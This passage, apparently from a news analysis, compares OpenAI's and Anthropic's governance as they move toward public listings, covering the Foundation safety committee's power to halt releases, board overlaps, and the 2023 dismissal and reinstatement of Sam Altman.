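OpenAI filed its own confidential papers in June, shortly after Anthropic. Axios expected it to publish them before Anthropic set its share price, so that investors could compare the two companies. But Altman said in September that OpenAI had delayed its plans, according to NPR. In the week of Anthropic's listing, he called competition between the developers "a race dynamic in the fog of war" and said it was bad.

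Because of the delay, OpenAI has not yet had to disclose publicly, under threat of investor lawsuits, what its safety commitments might cost. It can also avoid quarterly pressure from public shareholders for longer. But its private investors still expect a return, and outsiders know less about its finances than about Anthropic's.

OpenAI's rules are clearer than Anthropic's in one respect, because they let the safety committee of its nonprofit Foundation stop a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The Foundation can also remove every director of the company, whereas Anthropic's Trust can freely remove only three of seven. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for the many directors who sit on both OpenAI boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on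 the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

OpenAI's history also shows that a clear legal power may have little effect in practice. On 17 November 2023 its board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he returned four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than a concern about safety, so the episode did not test whether a board can stop a dangerous model. But the directors had the authority to dismiss him, and they lost because the company's staff and investors would not accept the decision. Anthropic's employees, who now own far more valuable shares, could revolt in a similar way if the trustees tried to remove directors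 over a delay.
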